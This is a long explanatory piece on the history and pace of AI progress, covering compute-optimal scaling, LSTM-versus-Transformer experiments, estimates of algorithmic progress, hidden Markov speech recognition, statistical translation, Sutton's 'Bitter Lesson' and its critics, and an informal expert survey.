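Kaplan and colleagues were wrong about how to divide extra compute between model size and text. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model about five times larger and only about twice as much text. Developers followed this advice, building very large models and training many of them on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 Transformers at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They found that model size and text should grow in equal proportion.

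They traced the earlier error partly to the way Kaplan's team set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The team gave every model the same schedule, designed for a long run of fixed length, and used the losses partway through as the results of shorter runs. A model stopped halfway through a long schedule does worse than one whose schedule ends at that point, so the method undervalued small models trained on a suitable amount of text. Many of Kaplan's models were also very small.

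Hoffmann's team split the shortfall above the floor into a part due to model size N and a part due to the number of tokens D:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute as its earlier Gopher, with 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, over 7 points more than Gopher. According to the formula, with corrected values for its constants, Chinchilla's extra text more than made up for its smaller size. Gopher's shortfall is about 0.18, with 0.05 from its size and 0.13 from its lack of text, while Chinchilla's is about 0.16, with 0.08 from each.

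*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) corrected one of Hoffmann's three fits, using 240 of the data points recovered from the colours of dots in a published chart. The original fit implied an optimum of 70 training tokens per weight, although Hoffmann's team had trained Chinchilla on 20. The team confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding had made the published values worse. The corrected fit gives about 20 and agrees with the other two methods. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the rule of 20 minimises the loss for a fixed amount of training compute. Developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model on far more text, because it costs less to run.

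### LSTMs against old and new Transformers

Gundlach and colleagues, mainly at MIT, studied how the Transformer's advantage changes with scale, which none of the teams above had set out to do. They trained three designs on the same web text: a single-layer LSTM that followed the careful recipe of Melis and colleagues, a "retro" Transformer with the features of about 2017, and a modern Transformer with later refinements. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million weights and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. The researchers tuned the learning rate in the same way for each design.

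The researchers compared the designs by compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. To reach a loss of 5.3, a loose threshold, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer. To reach a tighter threshold of 4.4, it needed 29 times as much. At the compute levels of 2017, they estimated the gap at about 77 times.

The gap grows because the LSTM's loss falls more slowly as compute increases. Its exponent was 0.067, compared with 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.089 for the retro one. Halving the loss above the floor would take about 31,000 times as much compute for the LSTM and about 1,700 times as much for the modern Transformer. The table uses the published constants, which are rounded, so its gaps differ slightly from the reported ones.

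| LSTM's compute (FLOP) | Its loss | Transformer's compute for the same loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 5.26 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 7 |
| 10^18 | 4.37 | 3.9 × 10^16 | 26 |
| 10^20 | 3.71 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 94 |
| 10^22 | 3.23 | 3.0 × 10^19 | 340 |

The refinements after 2017 achieved much less. The team removed them one at a time from a Transformer with 3.6 million weights. Moving the step that rescales the numbers inside each layer saved the most compute, a gain of 1.87 times. A newer way of marking positions gave a gain of 1.44 times, and a newer activation function, part of the small network in each layer, gave 1.17 times. Changing the learning-rate schedule made less than 5 per cent difference. Together, the changes tested gave less than a tenfold gain, which did not grow noticeably with scale.

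Four later refinements together gave a gain of only 1.33 times on the fitted curves, although their separate gains multiply to 3.55 times. Researchers have published many improvements to the Transformer since 2017, and combining their claimed gains would greatly exaggerate the progress.

### The same gain on older machines

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, so it is small when compute is scarce. On Gundlach's fitted curves, the two perform equally at about 10^13 FLOP, and the LSTM does better below that. A 1-MIPS machine, the usual equipment in AI laboratories until 1990, carries out about 30 trillion instructions in a year, which would have given the Transformer only a 1.4-fold advantage. On a 500-MIPS machine of 1998 running for a month, the advantage would have been about fourfold, as much as researchers could get by waiting two years for faster computers.

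These numbers are only illustrative, because the team fitted the curves to runs of 10^16 FLOP and more, and an instruction is not the same as a FLOP. But the trend is supported by Droppo and Elibol (2021), who trained both designs on 23,000 hours of voice commands at Amazon for *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*. They found the LSTM better at small sizes and the Transformer more efficient as size grew.

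Older computers also lacked the parallel hardware that makes attention fast. Attention's operations can all run at once, which is no advantage on a machine that executes one instruction at a time.

A laboratory that had invented something like the Transformer in the 1990s could therefore have tested it fairly, found little or no benefit and moved on. The Baidu team's advice to compare designs on small data sets would have led to the same mistake. Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers could still make this mistake, since a design that worsens small models could improve very large ones, and only those with enough compute would find out.

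### How firm the difference in slope is

Hestness and colleagues found that the design made no difference to the slope, but they compared the LSTM only with another recurrent network. Droppo and Elibol compared it with the Transformer and measured exponents of 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the Transformer, with the same loss floor for both. The Transformer's exponent was therefore 18 per cent higher, compared with 39 per cent higher in Gundlach's results. Only these ratios are comparable, because Droppo and Elibol worked with speech and Gundlach with text, which have different loss measures.

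There were only two experiments, and Gundlach's networks were tiny. Assuming the usual six operations per weight per token, the largest Transformer run used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The team put the 2023 level of training compute at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 65,000 times higher. Working back at their assumed growth of 4.1-fold a year gives about 3 × 10^18 FLOP for 2017, so even the 77-fold figure is an extrapolation to more than ten times the largest compute they tested.

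Small errors in slope become large over such distances. When the team varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent in each direction and held the curve fixed at 10^16 FLOP, their 3,360-fold estimate of total algorithmic progress by 2023 ranged from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. When they held only the constant fixed, it ranged from 17-fold to over two million-fold. The confidence intervals on the fitted exponents are very narrow, but they don't cover uncertainty from the choice of settings or the text.

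The experiment may also have been a poor test of the LSTM at scale. The largest LSTM had 384 units and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so about 19.3 million of its 20.5 million weights were in the vocabulary table, leaving little more than a million for the recurrent part. In training, the team traced its errors back over only 32 tokens. A two-layer version did worse, but researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs. However, the short passages of 128 tokens probably helped the LSTM, which has trouble using distant text.

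*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) tested a redesigned LSTM. For a given compute budget, the best xLSTM has more weights than the best Transformer, because its step for combining positions takes less compute. When performance is plotted against size, the two kinds of model fall close to a single line. The disadvantage that Gundlach measured may therefore be specific to the older LSTM, rather than common to every network that processes its input in steps. This changes little about the history, since nobody had the redesigned version in 2017.

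In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) reproduced several essential results on language with two-layer Transformers and passages of 100 tokens. This makes small experiments more credible in general, but it doesn't test the LSTM's slope. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) goes further and says that Gundlach and colleagues show "conclusively" that algorithmic progress has favoured large scales. That confidence is better justified for the direction of the effect than for any particular multiple, because a small change in the slope changes the totals a lot. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) also interprets Gundlach and colleagues' result as a rising exponent, which gives the biggest models the biggest gains.

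### The disputed total of 22,000

Gundlach's experiments were a response to *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which estimated that better algorithms between 2014 and 2023 were worth as much as 22,000 times more compute. That total comes from extending a halving time of about eight months over nine years. The paper cautions that no pair of models in its data showed even a 10,000-fold gain.

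Their own estimate of the Transformer's gain is 7.2 times, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.3 to 45.7. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 60-fold gain to them, but that figure comes from Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured it in 2020 on one translation test. The estimate of 7.2 also rests on the assumption that the gain is nearly the same at every scale, so it averages over a gap that widens with compute in the experiments.

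Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that a statistical comparison of published models cannot cleanly separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more data and compute, because companies decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. The estimate overstates progress if companies with better algorithms use less data, and understates it if they use more. In Whitfill's simulation, a true rate of 45 per cent a year could appear as 16.5 or 93 per cent.

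He also points out that the exponent for data is about 0.37 in experiments but about 0.04 in the historical estimate, and infers that the estimated rate of progress might be nine times too high. He calls this a first pass, and the correction is probably too large. A ninefold error in a growth rate would shrink the whole 22,000 to about 3, less than the smallest gap between LSTM and Transformer in Gundlach's main comparison. Some of the difference between the exponents must also come from the formulas, because the historical study's preferred version has no floor, which lowers the fitted exponent.

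Gundlach's alternative explanation is that the total gain depends on the scale at which it is measured. At very small scale, the changes they tested, together with other papers' estimates for better data, vocabularies and mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of the network for each token), give less than a hundredfold gain. At 2023 compute, their extrapolation gives a 352-fold gain from the move from LSTMs to Transformers, 3.7-fold from Hoffmann's better balance of model size and text, and 2.6-fold from everything else they counted, or about 3,360-fold in total. Estimates also vary in vision research, where *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated that the required compute halved every eight months, or slightly less, at 60 per cent accuracy and in less than one month at 88 per cent.

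The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. If a company trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer on more compute each year, the model's advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold.

The historical study has one sign of a break at 2017. Its researchers split their data at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 and compared the speed of algorithmic progress before and after. Progress was faster after every split, but the difference was pronounced only for the 2017 split. They did not treat this as strong evidence, because they had little data from before 2017 and the test could easily miss or distort a change.

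### What the slopes imply for the yearly pace

The exponents also allow a rough comparison between the effects of the design and of faster growth in compute. The table shows how much of the loss above the floor would disappear each year if Gundlach's exponents held at every scale. It uses the compute growth rates of milestone systems before 2010, systems whose compute doubled every six months, and notable language models after June 2017.

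| Design | Compute grows 1.48-fold a year | Fourfold | 9.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2.6% | 8.9% | 14.0% |
| Transformer | 3.6% | 12.1% | 18.9% |

Raising compute growth from the old rate to fourfold a year more than triples the yearly improvement of both the LSTM and the Transformer. Replacing the LSTM with the Transformer raises the yearly improvement by a little over a third and also brings a one-time gain. When compute grows fourfold a year, a 77-fold gain equals just over three years of compute growth, and a 7.2-fold gain equals almost a year and a half.

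In language research, the one-time gain, the steeper slope and the fastest growth in compute all came between 2017 and 2020. In vision, the growth in compute had started earlier. Language models could use 9.5 times more compute each year partly because the Transformer could spread its work over thousands of processors, which an LSTM could not do because it read one token after another.

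## Written accounts by researchers who worked through the earlier decades

Researchers published conflicting explanations of why AI progress was slow long before it sped up. Records of scores and compute, along with experiments on scale, offer a way to check these explanations.

### Ideas or machines

In the early 1970s Hans Moravec, a student of John McCarthy at Stanford's AI laboratory, was programming a computer to judge distance by comparing pairs of camera images. The laboratory's mainframe was hopelessly slow at this, and Moravec thought the field lacked computing power. McCarthy, who ran the laboratory, disagreed. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that McCarthy wrote many essays arguing that existing computers were sufficient for human-level AI. McCarthy thought the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins.

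Moravec's *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976) compared the processing power of computers with that of nervous systems and proposed ways of connecting many processors. McCarthy replied the same month in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the field's ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power of the day, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. He also believed that the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough.

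Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, held to his estimate that computers were between a hundred thousand and a million times too slow. He thought the shortfall was "distorting our work" by making some problems impossibly hard and creating others that a faster machine would not have. He wrote that early AI researchers had commonly suspected their computers were too small, but that the field had since ignored the possibility. McCarthy still disagreed in the later *Basic Questions*, where he gave his opinion that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough, if people had known how to program them.

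McCarthy's doubt about the ideas of 1976 has held up well. Nobody built today's systems by running 1976 programs on faster machines, and even among neural networks, some designs improve their predictions much more than others when given the same extra compute. His confidence in the machines of 1976 is harder to test, because a defender can blame any failure on the programming. Chess supports it a little, since better programs would have let a 1994 personal computer play at Kasparov's level. But a 1-MIPS machine, the kind most AI laboratories had in 1976, would need about 16 trillion years to perform as many operations as xAI used to train Grok 4. A method that reaches the same ability with far fewer operations may exist, but nobody has found one.

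Moravec's estimates of the computing power needed for a human-level machine were also uncertain. In 1974 he put it at one trillion operations a second, based on an estimate of the brain's switching operations. In the 1980s he estimated the computation done by the retina, scaled that up to the whole brain by the number of neurons, and got 10 trillion. In the 1990s he scaled up by volume instead and got 100 trillion. The machines of the 1970s were a million times slower than even the lowest of these estimates.

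### Many experts or one model

In 1971 a study group under Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, recommended that speech recognisers draw on many more sources of knowledge. The group listed six levels, from raw acoustics through sounds and words to sentences and meaning. Huang, Baker and Reddy recall in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (2014) that researchers expected the higher levels to require breakthroughs in AI. With money from DARPA, Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University built Hearsay along these lines, using modules that each handled one speciality and cooperated to interpret a sentence.

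Three later systems with Carnegie Mellon roots, Dragon, Harpy and Sphinx, dropped the separate experts and used a single hidden Markov model. Such a model treats speech as the output of a process that moves through a series of states, for example the successive sounds of a word. The computer cannot observe the states. It has only the audio, usually as one list of measurements every 10 milliseconds. The model therefore needs two sets of probabilities. One gives the chance of staying in a state or moving to the next, and the other gives the chance that a state produces a particular slice of audio. For a path through states s₁, s₂, s₃ and audio slices x₁, x₂, x₃, starting in s₁, the joint probability is

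P = P(x₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(x₂ | s₂) × P(s₃ | s₂) × P(x₃ | s₃)

A simple model of the word "see" has one state for "s" and one for "ee", and the audio has three slices: a hiss, another hiss and a tone. With invented numbers, the process stays in "s" with probability 0.6 or moves to "ee" with probability 0.4 and remains there. The "s" state produces a hiss 90 per cent of the time and a tone otherwise, while "ee" produces a hiss 20 per cent of the time and a tone otherwise. Two paths begin in "s" and end in "ee".

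| Hidden path | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| s, s, ee | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 | 0.156 |
| s, ee, ee | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 1 × 0.8 | 0.058 |

Together they give this audio a probability of 0.213 if the speaker said "see". A word with the same sounds in the opposite order would give it 0.008, so "see" fits about 26 times better. The recogniser multiplies each figure by the probability that its language model assigns to the word in that context, and chooses the word with the highest result.

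States make up sounds, sounds make up words, and words make up sentences, all within one very large hidden Markov model. Recognising a sentence means finding the most probable path through the model. The number of possible paths is enormous, so Harpy introduced beam search, which drops unpromising paths along the way. An algorithm estimates the model's probabilities from recordings by alternately working out which states probably produced the audio and adjusting the probabilities to fit.

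Linguists knew that such a simple model could not describe a natural language, and AI experts doubted that it could represent Newell's higher levels. Huang and his co-writers reply that the method makes no assumption about language itself. In a Markov process, only the current state affects what happens next, so a designer can make the model remember something, such as the previous word, by giving each possibility its own state. Such a model could represent all six of Newell's levels to a reasonable approximation.

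Newell's group was therefore right that knowledge at every level mattered but wrong about how to combine it. A single model uses evidence from all levels at once, whereas a specialist module that decides too early passes its mistake to the next. Many people took a harsher lesson from the episode, which Frederick Jelinek of IBM summed up in a quip that the language researcher Anna Rogers (2026) quoted in a talk: "Every time I fire a linguist, the performance of the speech recognizer goes up."

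Once the statistical model had become standard, improvement came from more recordings, finer states and faster search. Baker, one of Huang's co-authors, led the company that spent fifteen years developing the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking. The company's goal throughout was the best recognition that could run in real time on the desktop computers of the day, and Huang and colleagues credit its success more to algorithms that needed less computation than to lower error rates. A company with that goal will improve its product about as steadily as desktop computers improve.

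### Charles Wayne's tests

The third explanation concerns how sponsors and researchers ran the field. By the mid-1980s, language researchers had a credibility problem. Each proposal promised more than the one before, and at the end of the grant the team declared its problem solved and moved on to a harder one. By 1988 people had declared all of syntax solved, including part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. A paper presented that year on a tagger that passed a proper test got a surprisingly warm reception, because everyone knew the earlier claims were hollow.

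Charles Wayne restarted American funding for this work in the mid-1980s with the common task method, in which competing teams share data and take the same test. At first, government buyers objected that measurement can't turn water into gasoline, and researchers felt that they were back in first grade. Mark Liberman, who has written the best-known account of the period, thinks Wayne got the money because nobody could win on such a test by glamour or deceit, and kept getting it because sponsors could see progress. Researchers had resented being tested twice a year, but they were soon testing themselves every hour, and groups without funding joined in.

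Few computational linguistics papers had an evaluation section in the early 1990s, but nearly all did ten years later. When Eugene Charniak accepted a lifetime achievement award from the field's main association, he drew a timeline of his career with an S for statistics in the middle and said he would talk only about the second half.

Shared tests probably explain much of why the old pace felt linear. A team that tests hourly keeps whatever lowers the error a little and drops whatever raises it, so it makes a long series of small gains. The same routine tends to reject ideas that start out worse than the established method, even if they might become much better on larger machines. Sponsors also complained that systems did much better on academic tests than on the jobs that government and industry wanted done, a gap that Jack Godfrey, who worked with them, noticed. Tests can also stop being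 informative when human judges disagree with one another roughly as often as they disagree with the machine, as happens with part-of-speech tags. For decades, no automatic score could distinguish a machine's error from a difference of opinion.

Hardly any comparable scores exist from before Wayne's method, so no one can know whether it made progress faster. It did make progress visible and persuaded sponsors to keep paying.

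Speech researchers soon argued about where the small gains were leading. Makhoul and Schwartz (1995) reported in *State of the art in continuous speech recognition* that word error rates had fallen more than fivefold in a decade, or at least 15 per cent a year. At a colloquium of the US National Academy of Sciences, Makhoul's side held that the best systems made only about ten times as many errors as people, and that human-level systems would look much like existing ones. If errors kept falling by 15 per cent a year, a tenfold gap would close in about 14 years.

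Levinson (1994), in *Speech Recognition Technology*, took the minority view. He compared his colleagues to astronomers who kept adding circles to the Earth-centred model of the planets. Their predictions of position improved, and for a time were better than those of the crude early versions of the correct theory, but they would never have discovered gravity. He argued that speech researchers were improving transcription while ignoring meaning, and repeated the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's warning that climbing a tree looks like a first step towards the moon. He expected improvements to arrive "painfully slowly" and human-level recognition to take 40 to 50 years, after a revolution that put meaning first.

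Microsoft's system matched professional transcribers on Switchboard after about 22 years, without understanding the calls. Makhoul's side was closer to right about the method, although the final step was to replace the statistical mixtures inside the old models with deep networks. Levinson was right that it would take longer than the optimists thought. The linguist Geoffrey Pullum had also expected transcription to depend on understanding. In a 2016 comment on Language Log, he admitted that in the 1980s he had thought fully automatic recognition of connected speech was forty or fifty years away and would have bet against seeing it.

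### Neural networks before they worked

Supporters of neural networks saw the slow decades as a time when the right method lacked the data and machines it needed. Few researchers supported it in the meantime. Athanassios Protopapas, commenting on the same Language Log post, remembered a job interview in 1996 at BBN, an American company that built speech recognisers. He was finishing a doctorate on human speech perception and told his interviewers that he wanted to work on neural networks for speech recognition. He wrote that he was "almost laughed out of the room", and that the chief engineers cared only about hidden Markov models and thought neural networks would never work.

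The older models had the better scores in 1996, and the engineers wrongly assumed that this would last. The compute used for milestone systems doubled about every 21 months, growing some 256-fold between 1996 and 2010. After 2010 it doubled every 5.6 months, so another 256-fold increase took less than four years.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) traces a similar delay in translation. Researchers put a neural language model into a translation system in 2006, but the idea caught on only around 2014, when a paper reviving it won a prize at the field's main conference. The encoder-decoder design, in which one network reads the source sentence and another writes the translation, dates from 1997 but was not revived until 2013. In the meantime, chips had changed. For decades, transistors had needed proportionately less power as they shrank, and when that stopped, manufacturers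 sought speed by putting many processors side by side. Neural networks could use this hardware, unlike the older translation methods. The computer scientist Sara Hooker calls this a hardware lottery, because a method can win by happening to suit the machines that exist.

Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, describes the history of game-playing programs similarly. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon used this method in the 1990s to learn to play backgammon as well as the world's best players. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton said AlphaGo was in some sense just a scaled-up TD-Gammon, with a further innovation in the search.

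This explanation fits the records from around 2010 to 2012 better than the veterans' other explanations, but it is incomplete because researchers also had to learn how to train deep networks.

### Two trillion words

Language research had already gone through one wave of scaling, without neural networks. In 2005 Franz Och, who had joined Google the year before, gave an invited talk at a translation workshop. His final chart showed accuracy rising step by step as the training text doubled, up to well over a trillion words on more than a thousand processor cores. *First Tragedy, then Parse* draws on the memory of a co-author who was in the audience, and describes established academics fearing for their grant applications and students for their dissertations.

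Och's system combined two models. To translate a foreign sentence x, it looked for the English sentence y with the highest value of

P(y) × P(x | y)

The first factor is an ordinary English language model, which rewards fluent sentences and can be trained on any English text. The second, the translation model, measures how well y accounts for x and can be trained only on texts that exist in both languages. Google scaled up the language model, and by 2007 it had built an n-gram model by counting word sequences in 2 trillion tokens, more text than DeepMind used to train Chinchilla fifteen years later.

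Each doubling of the text improved the translation score BLEU by about the same amount, so each further gain of that size required as much new text as had already been used. Ten more doublings from 2 trillion tokens would have required about 2,000 trillion.

A deeper limit of counting is that most possible word sequences never appear in the text. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10^23 five-word sequences, and a text of 2 trillion tokens can contain at most one in 150 billion of them. Most of the rest are nonsense, but a great many are sensible phrases that nobody happened to write. When a phrase is missing, an n-gram model has to use shorter sequences, and it learns nothing about "the kitten slept on the couch" from "the cat slept on the sofa". It also ignores everything more than a few words back. A neural network stores each word as a list of numbers, and similar words get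 similar lists, so what the network learns about one also applies to the other.

Google's rivals took years to catch up. Commercial systems led the rankings for translation into English until 2013, when an academic group won on modest hardware using an efficient program called KenLM. Neural translation then came to dominate the yearly contests within about two years, and Google switched to it in 2016. Google's older system was still a lookup table of phrases when it was replaced, and none of the work on adding grammar or meaning to such systems produced a lasting invention.

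A translation researcher who lived through this period would remember one jump in 2005 and another between 2014 and 2016, with a long stretch of small gains in between. Both came before the Transformer. Saphra and colleagues take the first as reassurance that a rich company's lead in scale is temporary. The comparison looks weaker now, because the largest training run with a public estimate used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3 did five years earlier, and no university is near that scale.

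### "The Bitter Lesson"

In the best-known explanation, *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued in little more than a page that AI researchers had slowed themselves down by building their own understanding of chess, speech or vision into their programs. This always helped at first and was satisfying to do, but it later reached a plateau and even got in the way. The breakthrough came from search and learning, two general methods that improve as computing power grows. Sutton called the lesson bitter because these were not the methods researchers favored. He wrote that chess experts who had tried to capture human understanding of the game "were not good losers" when Deep Blue's massive search beat Kasparov.

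He argues that researchers worked as if computing power were constant, when much more always becomes available slightly after a typical project ends. The chess record allows a rough estimate of how long a hand-built advantage lasts. If a piece of expert knowledge adds 100 Elo points and each tenfold increase in compute adds 242, the advantage lasts until 2.6 times as much compute is available.

| Growth in compute | Doubling time | Time for compute to add 100 points |
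|---|---|---|
| ordinary AI laboratories, 1960–1990 | none | never |
| chess programs | 26 months | about 36 months |
| milestone systems before 2010 | 21 months | 29 months |
| ordinary AI laboratories after 1990 | 12 months | 16 months |
| milestone systems after 2010 | about 6 months | 8 months |

The first row counts against Sutton. If Moravec is right that the typical AI laboratory stayed at 1 MIPS for thirty years, computing power really was constant for its researchers, and building in knowledge was their best option. Even before 2010, a lead of more than two years was worth having and was long enough for a doctoral student to graduate on. The habit became harmful only when the lead shrank to a few months. The estimate assumes that expert knowledge is worth the same at every scale, but Sutton thinks its value falls, because built-in knowledge complicates a program and makes it less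 able to use new hardware.

Sutton's essay, one of the most influential accounts of the field's history, has no turning point in 2017. It appeared 21 months after the Transformer paper, but Sutton mentions neither the Transformer nor language models, and he describes language research as changing gradually over decades. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he explained that he had given talks on the idea at least a year before the essay appeared and was reacting to long experience, especially with symbolic AI.

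Rodney Brooks, a roboticist of the same generation, replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He objected that human ingenuity had only moved, since people still choose the network, label the data and design the training. Image-recognition networks work well, he argued, because people designed their first layers to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture, and learning that from scratch would take many times more computation. Networks do worse where people leave something out. One mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit, an error people avoid because they know stop signs are red. Brooks also held that Sutton had ignored the total cost, since chips were improving more slowly and only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs.

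He was right about who would pay. He also called this an unsustainable way to make progress, but in the seven years since, companies have multiplied their spending and their models have kept improving.

Another reply, *Reflections On The Bitter Lesson* (2020), argues that most advances came from inventing new structures that can use more compute. It claims that no amount of compute would let a plain 1990s network classify the ImageNet photographs, and that basic recurrent networks fall far short of Transformers on language even with much more compute and data. The later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support the second claim, since the LSTM's error fell more slowly than the Transformer's as compute grew.

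Sutton himself has since told Sequoia Capital's interviewers that researchers do need "fancy algorithms", as long as those algorithms scale with computation. Read that way, the bitter lesson is advice about which ideas to look for, and it no longer contradicts McCarthy's view that ideas were missing.

Methods with built-in knowledge still do better on some physics problems. Michael Nielsen's notes on the essay quote the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that some problems in the theory of subatomic particles are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become solvable once the designer builds in the symmetries of the physics. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind gives protein folding and molecular simulation as further examples. He thinks the lesson applies mainly where knowledge of the subject is weak. That would explain why it fits language and vision, where nobody can write down the rules,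 better than it fits physics.

In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (ICLR Blogposts), Anna Rogers points out that Sutton's warning covers the knowledge researchers build into a program but overlooks the knowledge in its training data. A chess program can generate endless games by playing itself, but a language model needs text written by people. On her view, large models depend on human knowledge more than ever, and researchers have less control over which knowledge gets in. She also cites OpenAI's exclusive access to data from FrontierMath, a mathematics test, when it reported its results. She argues that even if the company never trained on the problems, its wish to have them shows that task-specific human knowledge is still useful.

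Sutton partly agrees. He considers language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson, because they scaled enormously by training on internet text, but he expects them to stall when they have used it up. The reasoning models that appeared from 2024 complicate this forecast. Companies train them partly by trial and error on problems that a computer can check, which is closer to learning from experience than to copying text, and the progress Epoch AI measures sped up after they arrived.

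### Judgements in 2025 and 2026

Some results have surprised Sutton, but his view of the pace has changed less than that might suggest. In the 2025 interview, he told Patel that he had not expected neural networks to succeed at language, because "language seemed different". He said the old dispute over general methods and hand-built knowledge had ended, and general methods had "totally won". Researchers used to call search and learning weak methods because they did not draw on human knowledge. He also said his lesson was an observation about the past seventy years and need not hold for the next seventy.

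He nevertheless considers language models a dead end. They stop learning after training, since talking to a user doesn't change their weights, and they imitate what people say instead of finding out what happens when they act. Sequoia Capital reports his estimate that they represent about a quarter of intelligence. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build programs that keep learning from their own experience. The technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new example damages what the network has already learned. To address this, they give each weight its own learning speed, so that most of the network barely changes, and keep adding new, random units for training to shape.

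Benchmark gains do not settle this dispute, because nearly all benchmarks test models with fixed weights. Patel objected that developers could add continual learning to a language model without starting again. Javed conceded that a code-completion model from the company Cursor already updates its weights from its users' behaviour, though only in large batches pooled from many people.

Llion Jones, who co-wrote the Transformer paper and named the design, has a different worry. In a speech at the TED AI conference in San Francisco, reported by VentureBeat, he recalled that just before 2017 researchers were endlessly adjusting recurrent networks for small gains, and that the Transformer then made all that work seem irrelevant. He suspects that the field is now doing the same with small changes to the Transformer, and he is cutting back his own work on it. He blames pressure from investors and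 the fear that rivals will publish first. He said the Transformer came out of lunchtime conversations, with no pressure from management.

His account supports the popular story about 2017 more directly than any other veteran's here, and he has an obvious reason to see that year as a turning point. The experimental results support his account only in part. Careful tuning of recurrent networks produced large gains on the Penn Treebank up to 2017, and those networks had transformed machine translation only a year or two earlier.

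Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the AlexNet paper and co-founded OpenAI, leaves 2017 out of his chronology. Rodriguez (2026) summarises it in *The Age of Research Is Overrated. AI Engineering Is Winning* as an age of research from about 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and now a return to research with big computers. These names do not match the compute records. Training compute for notable language models grew about 9.5-fold a year between 2017 and 2020, at the end of the age of research, while training compute for the largest language models grew only about fivefold a year during the age of scaling. The division better describes where researchers looked for their next gain, since after GPT-3 the obvious thing to try was a bigger version of the same model.

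Rodriguez doubts that the new age will look much like the old one. Most leading models of 2026 still contain a Transformer, and their makers credit better data, reinforcement learning, memory and tool use for the gains.

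## Surveys asking researchers how fast their field was moving

Sutton, Brooks and the other researchers who wrote about the field's history are a small group, and most of them had taken sides in the disputes they describe. Surveys also reach people who never published their recollections. In 2012 Robin Hanson estimated that his own area of AI had come 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human ability in twenty years. Until 2017 he asked other experts he met to make the same estimate for their own areas.

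### Fifteen answers

The table gives most of the answers listed in *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) by AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on when AI might reach human ability. A dash means the list has no answer about the pace.

| Year | Expert | Subfield | Progress in 20 years | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | analogical reasoning | 5% | steady |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | knowledge representation | 10% | steady |
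| 2013 | Wendy Hall | computer-assisted training | 1% | – |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | language | 20% | – |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | constraint satisfaction | already past human level | – |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | robotic grasping | under 1% | faster |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | early stages of human vision | 5% | slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | constraint reasoning | 10% | slower |
| 2015 | David Kelley | analysis of big data | 5% | faster |
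| 2016 | Henry Kautz | language | 10% | faster |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | robotics | 5% | faster |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | explanations people can understand | under 0.5% | – |

Nine of the fifteen estimates are between 5 and 10 per cent. The clearest exception is constraint satisfaction, which means finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in drawing up a timetable. Faltings thought machines had surpassed people at it twenty years earlier, and Kautz agreed.

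Cardie's 20 per cent for language is the highest figure for any subfield that had not already passed human level. Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the best-known AI textbook, told Hanson he agreed with it. He thought speech recognition and translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, but that answering deeper questions still had far to go. Three years after Cardie, Kautz gave language only 10 per cent, although he believed progress was speeding up.

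The list is also inconsistent about how many people saw progress speeding up. According to the summary at the top, only one did, in the slowest subfield, but the table has four. Dollar was the only one when the page first appeared in December 2014, so AI Impacts probably never revised the summary after the other three answers came in.

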